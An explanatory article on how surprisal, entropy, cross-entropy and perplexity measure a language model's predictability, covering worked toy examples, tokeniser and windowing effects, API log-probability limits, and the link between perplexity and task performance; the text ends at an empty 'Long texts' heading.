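# Perplexity and entropy as measures of how predictable a language model's text is

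## What do surprisal, entropy and perplexity measure?

Perplexity and entropy are measures from information theory, the mathematical study of communication, that researchers use to describe how predictable a text is to a language model. A language model is a program that takes the beginning of a text and gives a probability to everything that could come next. When run on a finished text, it gives the probability of each word based on the words before it. Perplexity combines these probabilities into one number for the whole text, which is low if the model gave high probability to most of the words that came and high if it did not. Entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability over the options at one point in the text, regardless of which word came next.

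Engineers devised perplexity in the 1970s to compare speech recognition tasks, and it later became the standard quick test of a language model. More recently, people have also used it to detect machine-written text, on the assumption that language models can predict model output more easily than human prose. Both uses depend on a few definitions that are simple enough to work through by hand.

### From the next token to the whole text

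Language models process text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. English text has roughly one token per word, but other languages have more. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a German title of twelve words. At each position, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that are all above zero and add up to 1. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. In the textbook's example, a model with a vocabulary of only four words is given the text "So long and thanks for" and assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text so far, and runs the model again.

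Scoring an existing text works the same way, except that the text supplies each next token and the program only looks up the probability the model gave to it. The chain rule of probability then gives the probability of the whole:

P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given", so the last factor is the probability of the last token given all the tokens before it. The rule is exact, so any error in the result comes from the model's probabilities.

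Suppose a toy model has only four tokens, A, B, C and D, and at every step gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, whatever came before. Real models have vastly larger vocabularies, and their probabilities shift with every new token, but the arithmetic is the same. The text A B A D has probability 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.125, which is 1/128.

### Surprisal and entropy

The surprisal of a token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it:

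surprisal(w) = −log₂ p(w)

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. A has a surprisal of 1 bit, B has 2, and C and D have 3 each. Logarithms turn the chain rule's product into a sum, so A B A D has a total surprisal of 1 + 2 + 1 + 3 = 7 bits, and 2⁻⁷ is again 1/128. Jurafsky and Martin point out that programs always store language model probabilities as logarithms, because a long product of small numbers soon becomes too small for a computer to represent. A typical thousand-token text from the toy model has a probability of around 2⁻¹⁷⁵⁰, which is below the smallest positive number in ordinary double-precision arithmetic, about 2⁻¹⁰⁷⁴.

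The bits here are literally binary digits. Suppose A is written as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111. No code word is the beginning of another, so a message can be decoded without spaces between code words. A B A D becomes 0100111, which is seven bits. A token's surprisal is the length of its code word in a code matched to the model's probabilities, where likely tokens get short code words and unlikely tokens get long ones. The match is exact in this example because the probabilities are all powers of one half. For other probabilities, encoding long blocks of tokens together can make the match as close as desired.

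Entropy is the surprisal that the model's own probabilities lead one to expect, before the next token is known. It is the average over all possible next tokens, with each weighted by its probability:

H = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w)

The toy model's entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.125 × 3 + 0.125 × 3 = 1.75 bits at every step, because its probabilities never change.

The formula comes from Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the 1948 paper that founded information theory. Shannon required a measure of uncertainty to vary continuously with the probabilities and, when options are equally likely, to rise with their number. He also required that if one choice is split into successive choices, the uncertainties of the parts, weighted by how often each part arises, add up to the original uncertainty. Only the formula above meets all three requirements, apart from the choice of unit.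 The toy model illustrates the third, since choosing among its four tokens is equivalent to tossing a coin for A against the rest, tossing again for B against the rest in the half of cases where A loses, and tossing once more for C or D in the remaining quarter. Each toss has one bit of uncertainty, so the total is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75 bits. Shannon did not rely heavily on this derivation, and wrote that the definitions would have to be justified by their consequences.

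Entropy is zero only if a single token has all the probability. It is greatest if all tokens are equally likely, and for four tokens that maximum is 2 bits. People tend to overestimate how much one likely token reduces entropy. The toy model puts half its probability on one token, but its entropy is still 1.75 bits, not far below the maximum.

Surprisal and entropy are easy to confuse, partly because they share a unit. Entropy is calculated from the distribution before a token comes, so unlike surprisal it doesn't depend on which token then comes. In A B A D the surprisals are 1, 2, 1 and 3 bits, while the entropy is 1.75 bits at all four positions. No single token in the toy language can have a surprisal of 1.75 bits. The text's *mean* surprisal is also 1.75 bits, but only because the text contains likely and unlikely tokens in the proportions the model predicts. The mean surprisal is 1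 bit in A A A A and 3 bits in D D D D, although the entropy is still 1.75 bits at every step.

Surprisal and entropy can differ sharply at a single word. After "Once upon a", a decent model of English puts nearly all its probability on "time", so the entropy is very low. If the next word is "mattress", its surprisal is very high. At the start of a new paragraph the entropy is high, and almost any word that follows will have fairly high surprisal without being odd.

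As a model generates a longer text by random sampling, the mean surprisal of the text approaches the entropy. Shannon proved a general version of this for sources that produce symbols at random. In the toy model, the mean surprisal over four tokens can be anything from 1 to 3 bits, but over a thousand tokens it falls between roughly 1.70 and 1.80 bits about 95 per cent of the time.

### Perplexity

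Total surprisal is a poor way to compare texts, because every extra token adds to it. A text of eight As has a probability of 1/256, half that of A B A D, even though every token in it is the most likely one available. The difference is mostly due to length. Dividing total surprisal by the number of tokens corrects for this, and perplexity includes the same correction. Jurafsky and Martin define it as the nth root of the inverse of the text's probability, where n is the number of tokens. For A B A D that is the fourth root of 128, or about 3.36. For the eight As it is the eighth root of 256, which is exactly 2, and it would be 2 for any number of As.

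Software documentation usually puts it differently. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, the guide that goes with a widely used library of language models, defines perplexity as the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood, which is to say of the mean surprisal. The two definitions give the same number:

perplexity = P(text)^(−1/n) = 2^(−(1/n) × log₂ P(text)) = 2^(mean surprisal in bits)

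The middle step rewrites a number as 2 raised to the power of its logarithm. The last step uses the chain rule, by which the logarithm of the text's probability is a sum with one term for each token. A B A D has a mean surprisal of 7/4 = 1.75 bits, and 2^1.75 is about 3.36, as before. Any base gives the same perplexity, as long as the logarithm and the exponential share it. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, the mean surprisal is 1.213 nats, and e^1.213 is again about 3.36. Developers train a language model by minimising the mean surprisal of the training text, usually in nats, so raising e to the power of that training loss gives the perplexity.

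Perplexity is an average, so a long stretch of predictable text can hide a few very unlikely tokens. For example, adding an A to the end of A B A D lowers the perplexity from 3.36 to 3.03, although the improbable D is still there.

Perplexity holds the same information as mean surprisal, and its main advantage is that it is easier to picture. A fair die with k sides gives each side a probability of 1/k, and any series of throws has a perplexity of exactly k. So a distribution with a perplexity of k is as uncertain, on average, as a fair k-sided die. The toy model's perplexity of 3.36 means that its four unequal options are as uncertain as slightly more than three equally likely ones. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* also shows that, among long sequences of n tokens from a random source, one can for most purposes ignore all but about 2^(nH) and treat those as equally likely. There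 are 4¹⁰⁰, or 2²⁰⁰, possible toy texts of a hundred tokens, but nearly all of what the model would generate lies, roughly speaking, among 2¹⁷⁵ of them. That number is the perplexity raised to the hundredth power.

The inverse of a text's perplexity is the geometric mean of the probabilities of its tokens, which falls steeply if even a few of them are small. It is not the rate at which someone would guess the next token correctly, though the comparison with a die may suggest that. A perplexity of 3.36 has an inverse of about 0.30, but a person who always guesses A is right half the time. The four-word distribution after "So long and thanks for" also has an entropy of 1.75 bits, and hence the same perplexity, but the best guess there is right only 44 per cent of the time. With two options at 0.9 and 0.1, the perplexity is 1.38, whose inverse is 0.72, and the best guess is right 90 per cent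 of the time.

The perplexity of a text can be higher than the number of tokens in the vocabulary. In a language with only four tokens, the text D D D D has a perplexity of 8 if the model gives each D a probability of one eighth. A model that gave every token a probability of one quarter would score 4. Perplexity exceeds the vocabulary size when a model puts too much probability on tokens that don't appear.

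In 1977, Frederick Jelinek, Robert Mercer, Lalit Bahl and James Baker of IBM's speech recognition group introduced perplexity as a measure of how hard a recognition task is. They thought the obvious alternative, vocabulary size, was inadequate because a recogniser rarely has to choose among all its words. The grammar of the task rules most of them out at any given point. A system with a thousand words and a strict grammar can have an easier task than one that transcribes strings of digits, where there are ten options every time. This was true of early systems such as Harpy and Hearsay.

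IBM's competitors, working on a project funded by the US defence research agency ARPA, used a different measure called the branching factor, which is the plain average of the number of ways out of each state of the grammar. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, calls this a "false measure" and says that the IBM group introduced perplexity because of it. A plain average ignores how often speakers reach each state and how much the options there differ in probability. IBM's own test grammar produced nonsense such as "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol", while the ARPA task consisted of sensible questions about ships and their locations. Yet Jelinek puts the perplexity of the nonsense at about 7 and that of the ship questions at only 2. The comparison flattered IBM, but the reasoning is sound. Jelinek also admits that entropy measures the difficulty of recognising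 speech only approximately, because it ignores which words sound alike.

### When the writer and the model differ

Up to this point the entropy and the mean surprisal have agreed whenever the text was long and the toy model generated it. Usually somebody else wrote the text, either a person or another program, and the model that computes the probabilities (the scoring model) has only an imperfect idea of how that writer chooses. The relevant quantity is then the cross-entropy, the average surprisal of one source's text under another source's probabilities. If the writer picks tokens with probabilities q and the model gives them probabilities p, then:

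H(q, p) = −Σ q(w) log₂ p(w)

In the average surprisal of a text, the model determines each token's surprisal, and the writer determines its weight, which is how often the token appears. Suppose a writer picks the four toy tokens equally often, so the writer's own entropy is 2 bits. Under the toy model, the average surprisal is (1 + 2 + 3 + 3) / 4 = 2.25 bits, and the perplexity of a long text is about 4.76. A perfect model of this writer would achieve a perplexity of 4.

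A little algebra shows where the extra quarter of a bit comes from. Add and subtract the writer's own entropy, and the formula splits in two:

H(q, p) = −Σ q(w) log₂ q(w) + Σ q(w) log₂ (q(w) / p(w))

The left-hand sum is the writer's entropy. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the writer's distribution from the model's, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. For the evenly choosing writer it is 0.25 × (−1 + 0 + 1 + 1) = 0.25 bits. The best code for this writer gives every token two digits (00, 01, 10, 11). The toy model's code uses one digit fewer for every A but one more for every C and every D, so it averages 2.25 digits per token, and the extra 0.25 is the divergence. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Jurafsky and Martin conclude that cross-entropy is an upper bound on the writer's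 entropy, so of two models scoring the same source, the one with the lower cross-entropy is more accurate.

Here is how the toy model scores long texts by five writers. All figures except perplexity are in bits per token. A writer's own entropy is the uncertainty left for someone who knows exactly how the writer works and has read everything so far.

| Writer | Own entropy | Divergence | Cross-entropy | Perplexity |
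|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draws from the model's own probabilities | 1.75 | 0 | 1.75 | 3.36 |
| Picks all four tokens equally often, at random | 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 4.76 |
| Repeats A B C D in order, forever | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.76 |
| Always writes A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Always writes D | 0 | 3 | 3 | 8 |

The toy model gives the random writer and the one who repeats A B C D the same perplexity, although the random text is as unpredictable as a four-token language allows and the repeated text follows a fixed pattern. A better model would predict the pattern after a few tokens, and its perplexity would fall towards 1. The toy model cannot do this because its probabilities do not depend on earlier tokens. A high perplexity can therefore mean that the source is varied or that the model matches it poorly, and perplexity alone is not enough to tell which.

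Low perplexity is similarly ambiguous, because a text can be very predictable to a model without looking like a typical sample from it. The writer who always produces A scores 2, well below the 3.36 of text that the model generates at random.

The same split applies to real models. Jurafsky and Martin trained three simple models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested each on the same 1.5 million words from the newspaper. A model based only on how common each word is had a perplexity of 962. One that also used the preceding word had 170, and one that used the two preceding words had 109. From the first model to the third, bits per word fell from 9.9 to 6.8. All three were tested on the same text, so the whole fall of about 3.1 bits is a reduction in divergence.

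It is harder to tell how much divergence remained at a perplexity of 109, because nobody knows the true entropy of newspaper English. Shannon tried to estimate the entropy of English by having people guess a text letter by letter. Estimates from models give only an upper bound on it. Even that bound depends on treating the mean surprisal of one long text as the cross-entropy of its source, which assumes that the source's statistics do not change over time. According to the textbook, natural language breaks this assumption.

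### Which distribution is it?

Perplexity depends on the probabilities used to calculate it, so two versions of the same language model can give the same page different perplexities. Developers first train a base model only to predict text. This training lowers its cross-entropy on an enormous collection of web pages and other writing, so its probabilities estimate how writing of that sort tends to continue. Most models that people talk to are then post-trained. Jurafsky and Martin list the usual stages as training on examples of instructions and good responses, training towards answers that human or machine judges prefer, and training on problems with checkable solutions. After post-training, the probabilities reflect what a good assistant would write next rather than what the average document would contain next.

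Temperature is a setting that changes the distribution again during generation. As Jurafsky and Martin describe it, the program divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before softmax turns them into probabilities. This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power of 1/temperature and rescaling the results to sum to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. At 0.5, the toy model's probabilities become roughly 0.73, 0.18, 0.05 and 0.05, and the entropy falls from 1.75 to 1.19 bits. At 2, they flatten to about 0.37, 0.26, 0.18 and 0.18, with an entropy of 1.94 bits. As the temperature approaches zero, the program ends up always choosing the most likely token, which is A in the toy language.

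Temperature also matters for scoring, because whoever scores a text seldom knows what temperature the program used to write it. Text that the toy model generates at a temperature of 0.5 has a perplexity of about 2.28 under the sharpened probabilities that produced it. The same text has a perplexity of about 2.57 under the model's ordinary probabilities, still well below the 3.36 for text it generates at a temperature of 1.

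## How is perplexity computed on a real text, and when can two figures be compared?

Computing the perplexity of a real text takes a few lines of code and a language model whose probabilities can be read. But the calculation involves several choices, so two people who score the same text with the same model can get noticeably different numbers.

### From a text to a number

The choice of scoring model also determines the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, because each model works only with the tokens it learned in training. Since a finished text supplies all its tokens in advance, the model can compute the next-token distribution at every position in one run. The evaluation code then looks up the log-probability of each actual token, averages these values, reverses the sign and exponentiates to get the perplexity.

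The first token has nothing before it, so Hugging Face's code gives it no score, and a text of n tokens yields n − 1 surprisals. If the model has a special start marker, one can put it in front of the text and score the first token as well. This choice can greatly change the perplexity of a short text. Suppose a model gives the four tokens of "Once upon a time" probabilities of 0.001, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.98. The perplexity is 6.9 with the first token and 1.3 without it. In a text of a thousand tokens, including an equally unlikely first token would raise the perplexity by less than 1 per cent.

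The next few tokens have very little context too. *Ask a Local* (2025) describes a method for finding false statements in an answer by comparing the perplexities that several models give to its words. Since the models' perplexities are on different scales, the method rescales each model's figures using the question before the answer. The rescaling skips up to five tokens at the start of the question because perplexity is often higher there.

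### Windows and prompts

A model's context length is the maximum number of tokens it can process at a time. For GPT-2, this is 1,024 tokens. The simplest way to score a longer text is to cut it into separate windows of that size and score each one alone. But then the tokens at the start of each window have almost no context, which generally raises their surprisal.

Overlapping windows reduce this problem. In Hugging Face's example, the window moves forward 512 tokens at a time. The model reads all 1,024 tokens in the window, but the program averages only the surprisals of the tokens it has not yet scored. After the first window, every token it scores therefore has at least 512 tokens of context. On WikiText-2, a standard test set of Wikipedia text, the large version of GPT-2 has a perplexity of 19.44 with separate windows and 16.44 with overlapping ones. The model and the text are the same,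 but perplexity falls by 15 per cent, or about 0.24 bits per token. Another model with a reported perplexity of 18 would therefore look better than GPT-2 if GPT-2 were scored with separate windows, but worse if it were scored with overlapping ones.

Moving the window one token at a time gives each token as much context as the model can take, but it requires a separate run for almost every token. Moving it 512 tokens at a time requires only about twice as many runs as using non-overlapping windows.

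To combine the results from different windows, the program should add up all the surprisals and divide by the total number of scored tokens. Averaging the perplexities of the windows gives a different answer. If two equally long windows have perplexities of 4 and 16, the perplexity of the whole is 8, while the plain average is 10.

A prompt changes the score in a similar way. An answer's perplexity given the question is a different quantity from its perplexity alone, and is usually lower because the question makes the answer easier to predict. The score also depends on whether it includes the question's own tokens. If a 50-token question has a mean surprisal of 4 nats per token and the 100-token answer after it has a mean of 2, the answer's perplexity is 7.4, but the perplexity of the two together is 14.4.

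Post-trained models add a choice about how to present the text, because developers train them on conversations in a fixed layout, the chat template, with special tokens that mark where each turn begins. A paragraph can be scored as plain text, as a user's message or as the model's reply, and the model may give it different probabilities in each case. Comparing two texts is safest when both are scored the same way.

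### When the tokens differ

Different model families usually split text into tokens differently, which makes their per-token perplexities incomparable even if everything else matches. For example, two models might both give a 1,000-character passage a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or 1,000 bits in total. If one model splits the passage into 250 tokens, it averages 4 bits per token and has a perplexity of 16. If the other splits it into 200 tokens, it averages 5 bits per token and has a perplexity of 32, even though it predicted the passage equally well. *Objective vs. Search* (2026), a study of what makes a good tokeniser, describes this as a bias against tokenisers that produce shorter sequences.

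The usual remedy is to divide total surprisal by the number of characters or bytes, which is the same for both models. Both score 1 bit per character on this passage. A byte is a unit of computer storage, and in UTF-8, the usual encoding, a plain English letter takes one byte. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion from a mean surprisal in nats:

bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) × (nats per token) / ln 2

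Dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, converts nats to bits. If the starting figure is a perplexity, its natural logarithm gives the value in nats. Counting characters instead of bytes gives bits per character.

Bits per byte is a poor measure for comparing languages. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) points out that a character in the Khmer script typically takes three bytes. If a model needs 6 bits to encode either a Khmer character or a one-byte Latin letter, it scores 2 bits per byte in Khmer and 6 in the Latin script. Per-token perplexity can also mislead. When a tokeniser breaks an unfamiliar script into many small pieces, the total bits are divided by more tokens, so perplexity can be low for a language the model hardly knows. Comparing total bits on translations of the same text avoids both problems.

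Even within one language, bits per byte does not remove every effect of the tokeniser. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, tested this with untrained models that give every token in the vocabulary the same probability. If the measure were neutral, such models would all tie, since none of them has learned anything. Their surprisal is log₂ V at every token, where V is the vocabulary size, so the score is:

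bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) × log₂ V

A larger vocabulary raises the second factor and lowers the first, but the two changes don't cancel out. On English web text, with a common type of tokeniser that builds its vocabulary from data by merging frequent neighbouring pieces, the score was lowest at a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. Because this tokeniser turns common strings into single tokens, even uniform guessing over the vocabulary assigns a higher probability to ordinary text than to gibberish. A tokeniser that cuts text into blocks of a fixed number of bytes learns nothing from data, and an untrained model using it scores exactly 8 bits per byte whatever the block size.

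Schaeffer and Koyejo also prove that no measure can fix this without losing another useful property. If untrained models with different tokenisers make different predictions, no measure can give those models the same score, give identical predictions identical scores, and rank the true distribution above every other. Bits per byte doesn't meet the first condition, and it can't separate the model's contribution from the tokeniser's. It is still the right measure of which tokeniser and model together encode a text in the fewest bits, and Schaeffer and Koyejo accept it for that purpose.

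### Two conversions

Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1992), in *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English*, reported their result per character so that results could be compared without first agreeing on a vocabulary. Their model predicted each word from the two before it and was trained on 583 million words of news, office letters, parliamentary debates and other text. They tested it on the Brown Corpus, about a million words of American prose printed in 1961, and got 1.75 bits per character.

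Converting 1.75 bits per character to bits per word requires the average number of characters per word, including spaces and punctuation, because the model had to predict those too. The corpus has 5.96 million characters and, by its compilers' count, 1,014,312 words, or 5.88 characters per word. This gives 1.75 × 5.88 = 10.3 bits per word and a perplexity of 2^10.3, or about 1,250.

Some sources give a much lower figure for the same experiment, 7.95 bits per word, or a perplexity of 247. Dividing 7.95 by 1.75 gives only 4.5 characters per word, which is about right for the letters alone. But the 1.75 bits are an average over all characters, including spaces and punctuation, so leaving those out of the conversion makes the per-word figure too low.

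Perplexity also depends on what the model has to predict. The vocabulary used by Brown and colleagues had 293,181 spellings but still lacked about 1 per cent of the words in the running text. A word model can treat every missing word as a single "unknown" token, which is easier to predict than the word itself. Their model had to spell these words out character by character, which accounted for 0.08 of its 1.75 bits per character. Capital letters and spacing accounted for another 0.06. Without these three items, the total falls to 1.61 bits per character, and the perplexity per word falls from about 1,250 to about 700.

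The second conversion starts from a per-token figure. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) scored 925 Reddit stories with the open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B. They plotted each story's total surprisal against its length in tokens and fitted a straight line with a slope of 2.56 nats per token. The perplexity is e^2.56, or 12.9. Mistaking the nats for bits would give 2^2.56, or 5.9, so readers need to know the unit of a published loss before converting it.

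In bits, the slope is 2.56 / 0.693 = 3.69 per token. Using the rule of thumb of four characters per token, that is 0.92 bits per character. Zhong and colleagues cite a range of three to four characters per token for English, and at three the result is 1.23 bits per character. An exact conversion requires counting the characters in the stories.

| Measurement | Characters per unit | Bits per character | Bits per unit | Perplexity |
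|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues, per word | 5.88 | 1.75 | 10.3 | 1,250 |
| Zhong and colleagues, per token | 4 | 0.92 | 3.69 | 12.9 |
| The same, with shorter tokens | 3 | 1.23 | 3.69 | 12.9 |
| The same, restated per word | 5.88 | 0.92–1.23 | 5.4–7.2 | 43–151 |

The raw perplexities, 1,250 and 12.9, differ by a factor of nearly a hundred. When both are restated for words of the same length, the factor falls to between 8 and 29. Perplexity grows exponentially with entropy, so the gap looks large in any unit. The newer model needs 30 to 47 per cent fewer bits per character, and some of that reduction may come from the texts, since Reddit stories differ from the mixed prose of the Brown Corpus.

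### What entropy needs in addition

Perplexity uses one probability at each position, while entropy uses the whole distribution. Someone who runs the model on their own machine can get both from the same run, but entropy involves far more numbers. Mistral Small 3.1, an open-weight model, has a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, so scoring a thousand positions produces about 131 million probabilities, of which perplexity uses a thousand.

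Many of the best-known models run only on their developers' servers, and outsiders see only what the programming interface returns. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its main interfaces, users can request log-probabilities for the tokens that the model generates, along with up to 20 of the most likely options at each step. The interface doesn't provide them for text that the user supplies, so it can't be used to score a finished document. If a generated token is outside the top 20, the interface returns −9999 in place of its log-probability. Including one such value in the average by mistake would multiply the perplexity of a thousand-token reply by about 22,000.

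Some models return no log-probabilities. Users in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quoted an error message that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* documents an interface that accepts requests written for OpenAI's software but ignores the log-probabilities setting. Google Cloud documents log-probabilities for generated tokens and the top candidates at each step. However, a user, J_Kvt, reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that neither model returned any, though the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still did.

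With only the top few probabilities, one can estimate entropy but not compute it exactly. Take the toy model from the previous section, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125 and an entropy of 1.75 bits, and suppose an interface shows only the top two. There are several ways to handle the missing quarter:

- Adding up the visible terms and ignoring the rest gives 1 bit. Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo (2025), in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, estimate entropy this way.
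- Treating the missing quarter as one extra token gives 1.5 bits. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, do this, as does *Entropy Heat-Mapping* (2025).
- Rescaling the visible probabilities to add up to 1, the method in *HALT* (2026), gives 0.92 bits.

All of these are too low, and in general none of them can exceed the true entropy. Spreading the missing probability evenly over the hidden tokens gives an upper limit. Here that limit is 1.75 bits, which equals the true entropy because the two hidden tokens are equally likely.

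With 20 visible tokens, the error is often small. Moslonka and colleagues examined 180,000 tokens generated by Mistral Small 3.1 and found that the ten most likely tokens left out less than 0.0001 of the probability at the median position. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.999 between top-20 entropy and exact entropy. This supports using top-20 entropy to rank positions by uncertainty, but it doesn't show that the values themselves are accurate, because an estimate that was always a fifth too low would also correlate perfectly.

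The size of the bias depends on the model. According to *HALT*, the top 20 tokens hold between 95 and 99.7 per cent of the probability across 12 models. A missing 5 per cent spread evenly over 100,000 tokens would add about 1 bit of entropy, whereas a missing 0.3 per cent would add less than 0.1 bits. The bias also tends to be largest where a model is most uncertain, because a flat distribution leaves more probability outside the top 20.

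Moslonka and colleagues note that OpenAI's interface and vLLM, a popular program for running open models, typically return log-probabilities calculated at a temperature of 1, whatever temperature the user chose for generation. Entropy computed from them is therefore too high for text generated at a low temperature.

For these reasons, people usually score a closed model's writing with an open model. The resulting perplexity includes the divergence between the two models. The entropy at each step is also the scoring model's, and the model that wrote the text may have had much lower entropy.

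## Does lower perplexity mean a better model?

If two models are scored on the same text, with the same windows and in comparable units, the one with lower perplexity predicts that text better. But people usually want to know which model answers questions better or makes fewer mistakes, and perplexity is only indirect evidence about that.

Lower perplexity is at least some evidence of a better model, and it is easy to obtain. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss that developers already minimise in training. Any ordinary text can serve as the test, because the right answer at each position is whatever comes next in the text, so nobody has to write or mark questions. Perplexity also changes gradually, whereas a model's answer to a multiple-choice question flips from wrong to right only when the correct option becomes more probable than all the others, though its probability may have been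 rising for a long time. According to *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), accuracy on a single task varies considerably between checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. Perplexity and bits per byte are often more reliable.

Loss also falls predictably as models grow. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used formula, which in simpler letters is:

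loss = E + A / p^α + B / d^β

Here p is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), d is the amount of training data, and researchers fit the other five values to their results. As p and d grow, the last two terms shrink and the loss approaches E, which scaling can't reduce. E corresponds roughly to the entropy of the text, and the other terms to the divergence that a larger model can still reduce. This pattern is easy to miss if the models are badly tuned. For models of 4 to 34 million parameters, Lourie and colleagues found no scaling law when they tried only 4 training configurations at each size, and needed 256 to find an accurate one.

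### From loss to task performance

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of whether a model's loss predicts its performance on other tasks, in *LLMs on the Line*. They plotted loss on general text against loss on nine question-answering tasks for over 6,000 checkpoints, some from their own models and some from published ones. Then they changed one ingredient at a time and checked whether the new models fell on the same curve. Changing the model's size, context length or optimiser settings made almost no difference, and replacing the transformer, the standard architecture, with a quite different one, Mamba, barely moved the curve. Changing the training data moved it a lot. So two models that learned from the same data and reached the same loss should do about equally well on the tasks, even if they differ in size or architecture.

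*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found something similar with several ways of stretching a limited supply of training data. Models of all sizes fell on a single curve of task performance against bits per byte, whether performance meant average accuracy on five tasks or the bits per byte of the correct answers on harder tasks.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues' result is somewhat circular because they measured task performance as the surprisal of the correct answer given the question, which is itself a kind of perplexity. This measure can improve without the model getting more questions right. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, their Mamba model never did better than chance, yet its loss on the correct answers followed the predicted curve as closely as it did on any other task.

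A fall in perplexity is weak grounds for expecting improvement on any one task. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them, or 39 per cent. On the others, performance was noisy, showed no trend, jumped suddenly, rose and then fell, or got worse. This can still be consistent with the findings of Mayilvahanan and colleagues, because models with equal loss can perform equally well on a task even if performance doesn't improve steadily as loss falls.

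The choice of test text also affects whether lower perplexity means a better model. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on C4, which consists of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a more mixed collection. For a given perplexity on web text, the RedPajama models seemed to do better on CoQA, a set of conversational questions, but for a given perplexity on computer code, the C4 models seemed to do better. RedPajama contains a good deal of code, so its models probably predict code well without being correspondingly good at conversation.

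Even among models trained on similar data, one with lower loss sometimes does worse on tasks. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares a wide model of 64 layers with a narrow one of 256 layers. The wide model had a clearly lower training loss but did slightly worse on tasks. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), models with lower loss before further training on reasoning problems usually reasoned better afterwards, but three of the five groups of models included cases where a model with lower loss reasoned worse.

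The test text also has to be new to the model. A model that has memorised a passage gives its tokens probabilities close to 1, which doesn't show how well it would predict other text. Suppose a model has a perplexity of 12 on fresh text but has memorised 5 per cent of the tokens in a test set. Its perplexity on the test set would be about 12^0.95, or 10.6, making it look like a noticeably better model. A teaching glossary from VIPS warns that people can game perplexity by training on the evaluation text or something close to it. Developers can also train on test text by accident, because they collect public web pages in bulk and test sets such as WikiText-2 come from such pages. Text published after the developers gathered their training data is safer, but it covers different subjects, so the result isn't comparable with figures from an older test set.

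### The doubt from speech recognition

Perplexity was first used in speech recognition, where researchers were also the first to doubt it. A traditional speech recogniser scores each candidate sentence by how well it fits the sound and how probable it is under a language model. Its word error rate is roughly the share of words it gets wrong. Language Log's *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise* reports an experiment in which Chin-Hui Lee and I-Fan Chen changed only the recogniser's language model.

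| What the language model uses | Perplexity | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| The two preceding words | 58 | 5.1% |
| The preceding word | 110 | 7.4% |
| Only how common each word is | 742 | 32.8% |
| Nothing (all 5,000 words equally likely) | 4,987 | 69.2% |

Differences as large as these clearly matter, but developers more often have to choose between models that are close together, and perplexity is less helpful for that. In *Towards Improved Language Model Evaluation Measures* (1999), Clarkson and Robinson compared an ordinary model based on the two preceding words with a weighted mixture of several smaller models. Such mixtures tended to have lower perplexity without making fewer errors, so Clarkson and Robinson trained one on 42 per cent of the data, which brought its perplexity level with the ordinary model's at 134.4. The mixture got 39.3 per cent of words wrong, compared with 37.9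 per cent for the ordinary model.

The two models also gave the correct words almost the same spread of high and low probabilities, so the difference had to lie in the probabilities they gave to words that didn't appear. If a model gives the correct word a probability of 0.3, it might spread the remaining 0.7 over seventy other words at 0.01 each, or it might put 0.6 on a single word that sounds similar. The correct word's surprisal is 1.74 bits either way, but the recogniser is more likely to pick the wrong word in the second case.

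Clarkson and Robinson then tried a measure that takes account of the other words by giving the model's entropy at each step a weight of 10 per cent. Across 50 language models, its rank correlation with word error rate was 0.965, where 1 means the two rank the models identically, compared with 0.955 for perplexity alone. Perplexity predicted error rates well overall but was less reliable for particular comparisons, especially between models of different types. Chen, Beeferman and Rosenfeld found in 1998 that perplexity predicted errors well for simple models trained on suitable text and less well for others. Ito, Kohda and Ostendorf (1999) describe the same pattern in *A new metric for stochastic language model evaluation*.

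A related problem arises in newer models that generate speech directly as tokens. *On the Fallacy of Global Token Perplexity in Spoken Language Model Evaluation* (2026) reports that other measures match listeners' ratings more closely than perplexity over all tokens, and that using them changes how the models compare.

### Long texts

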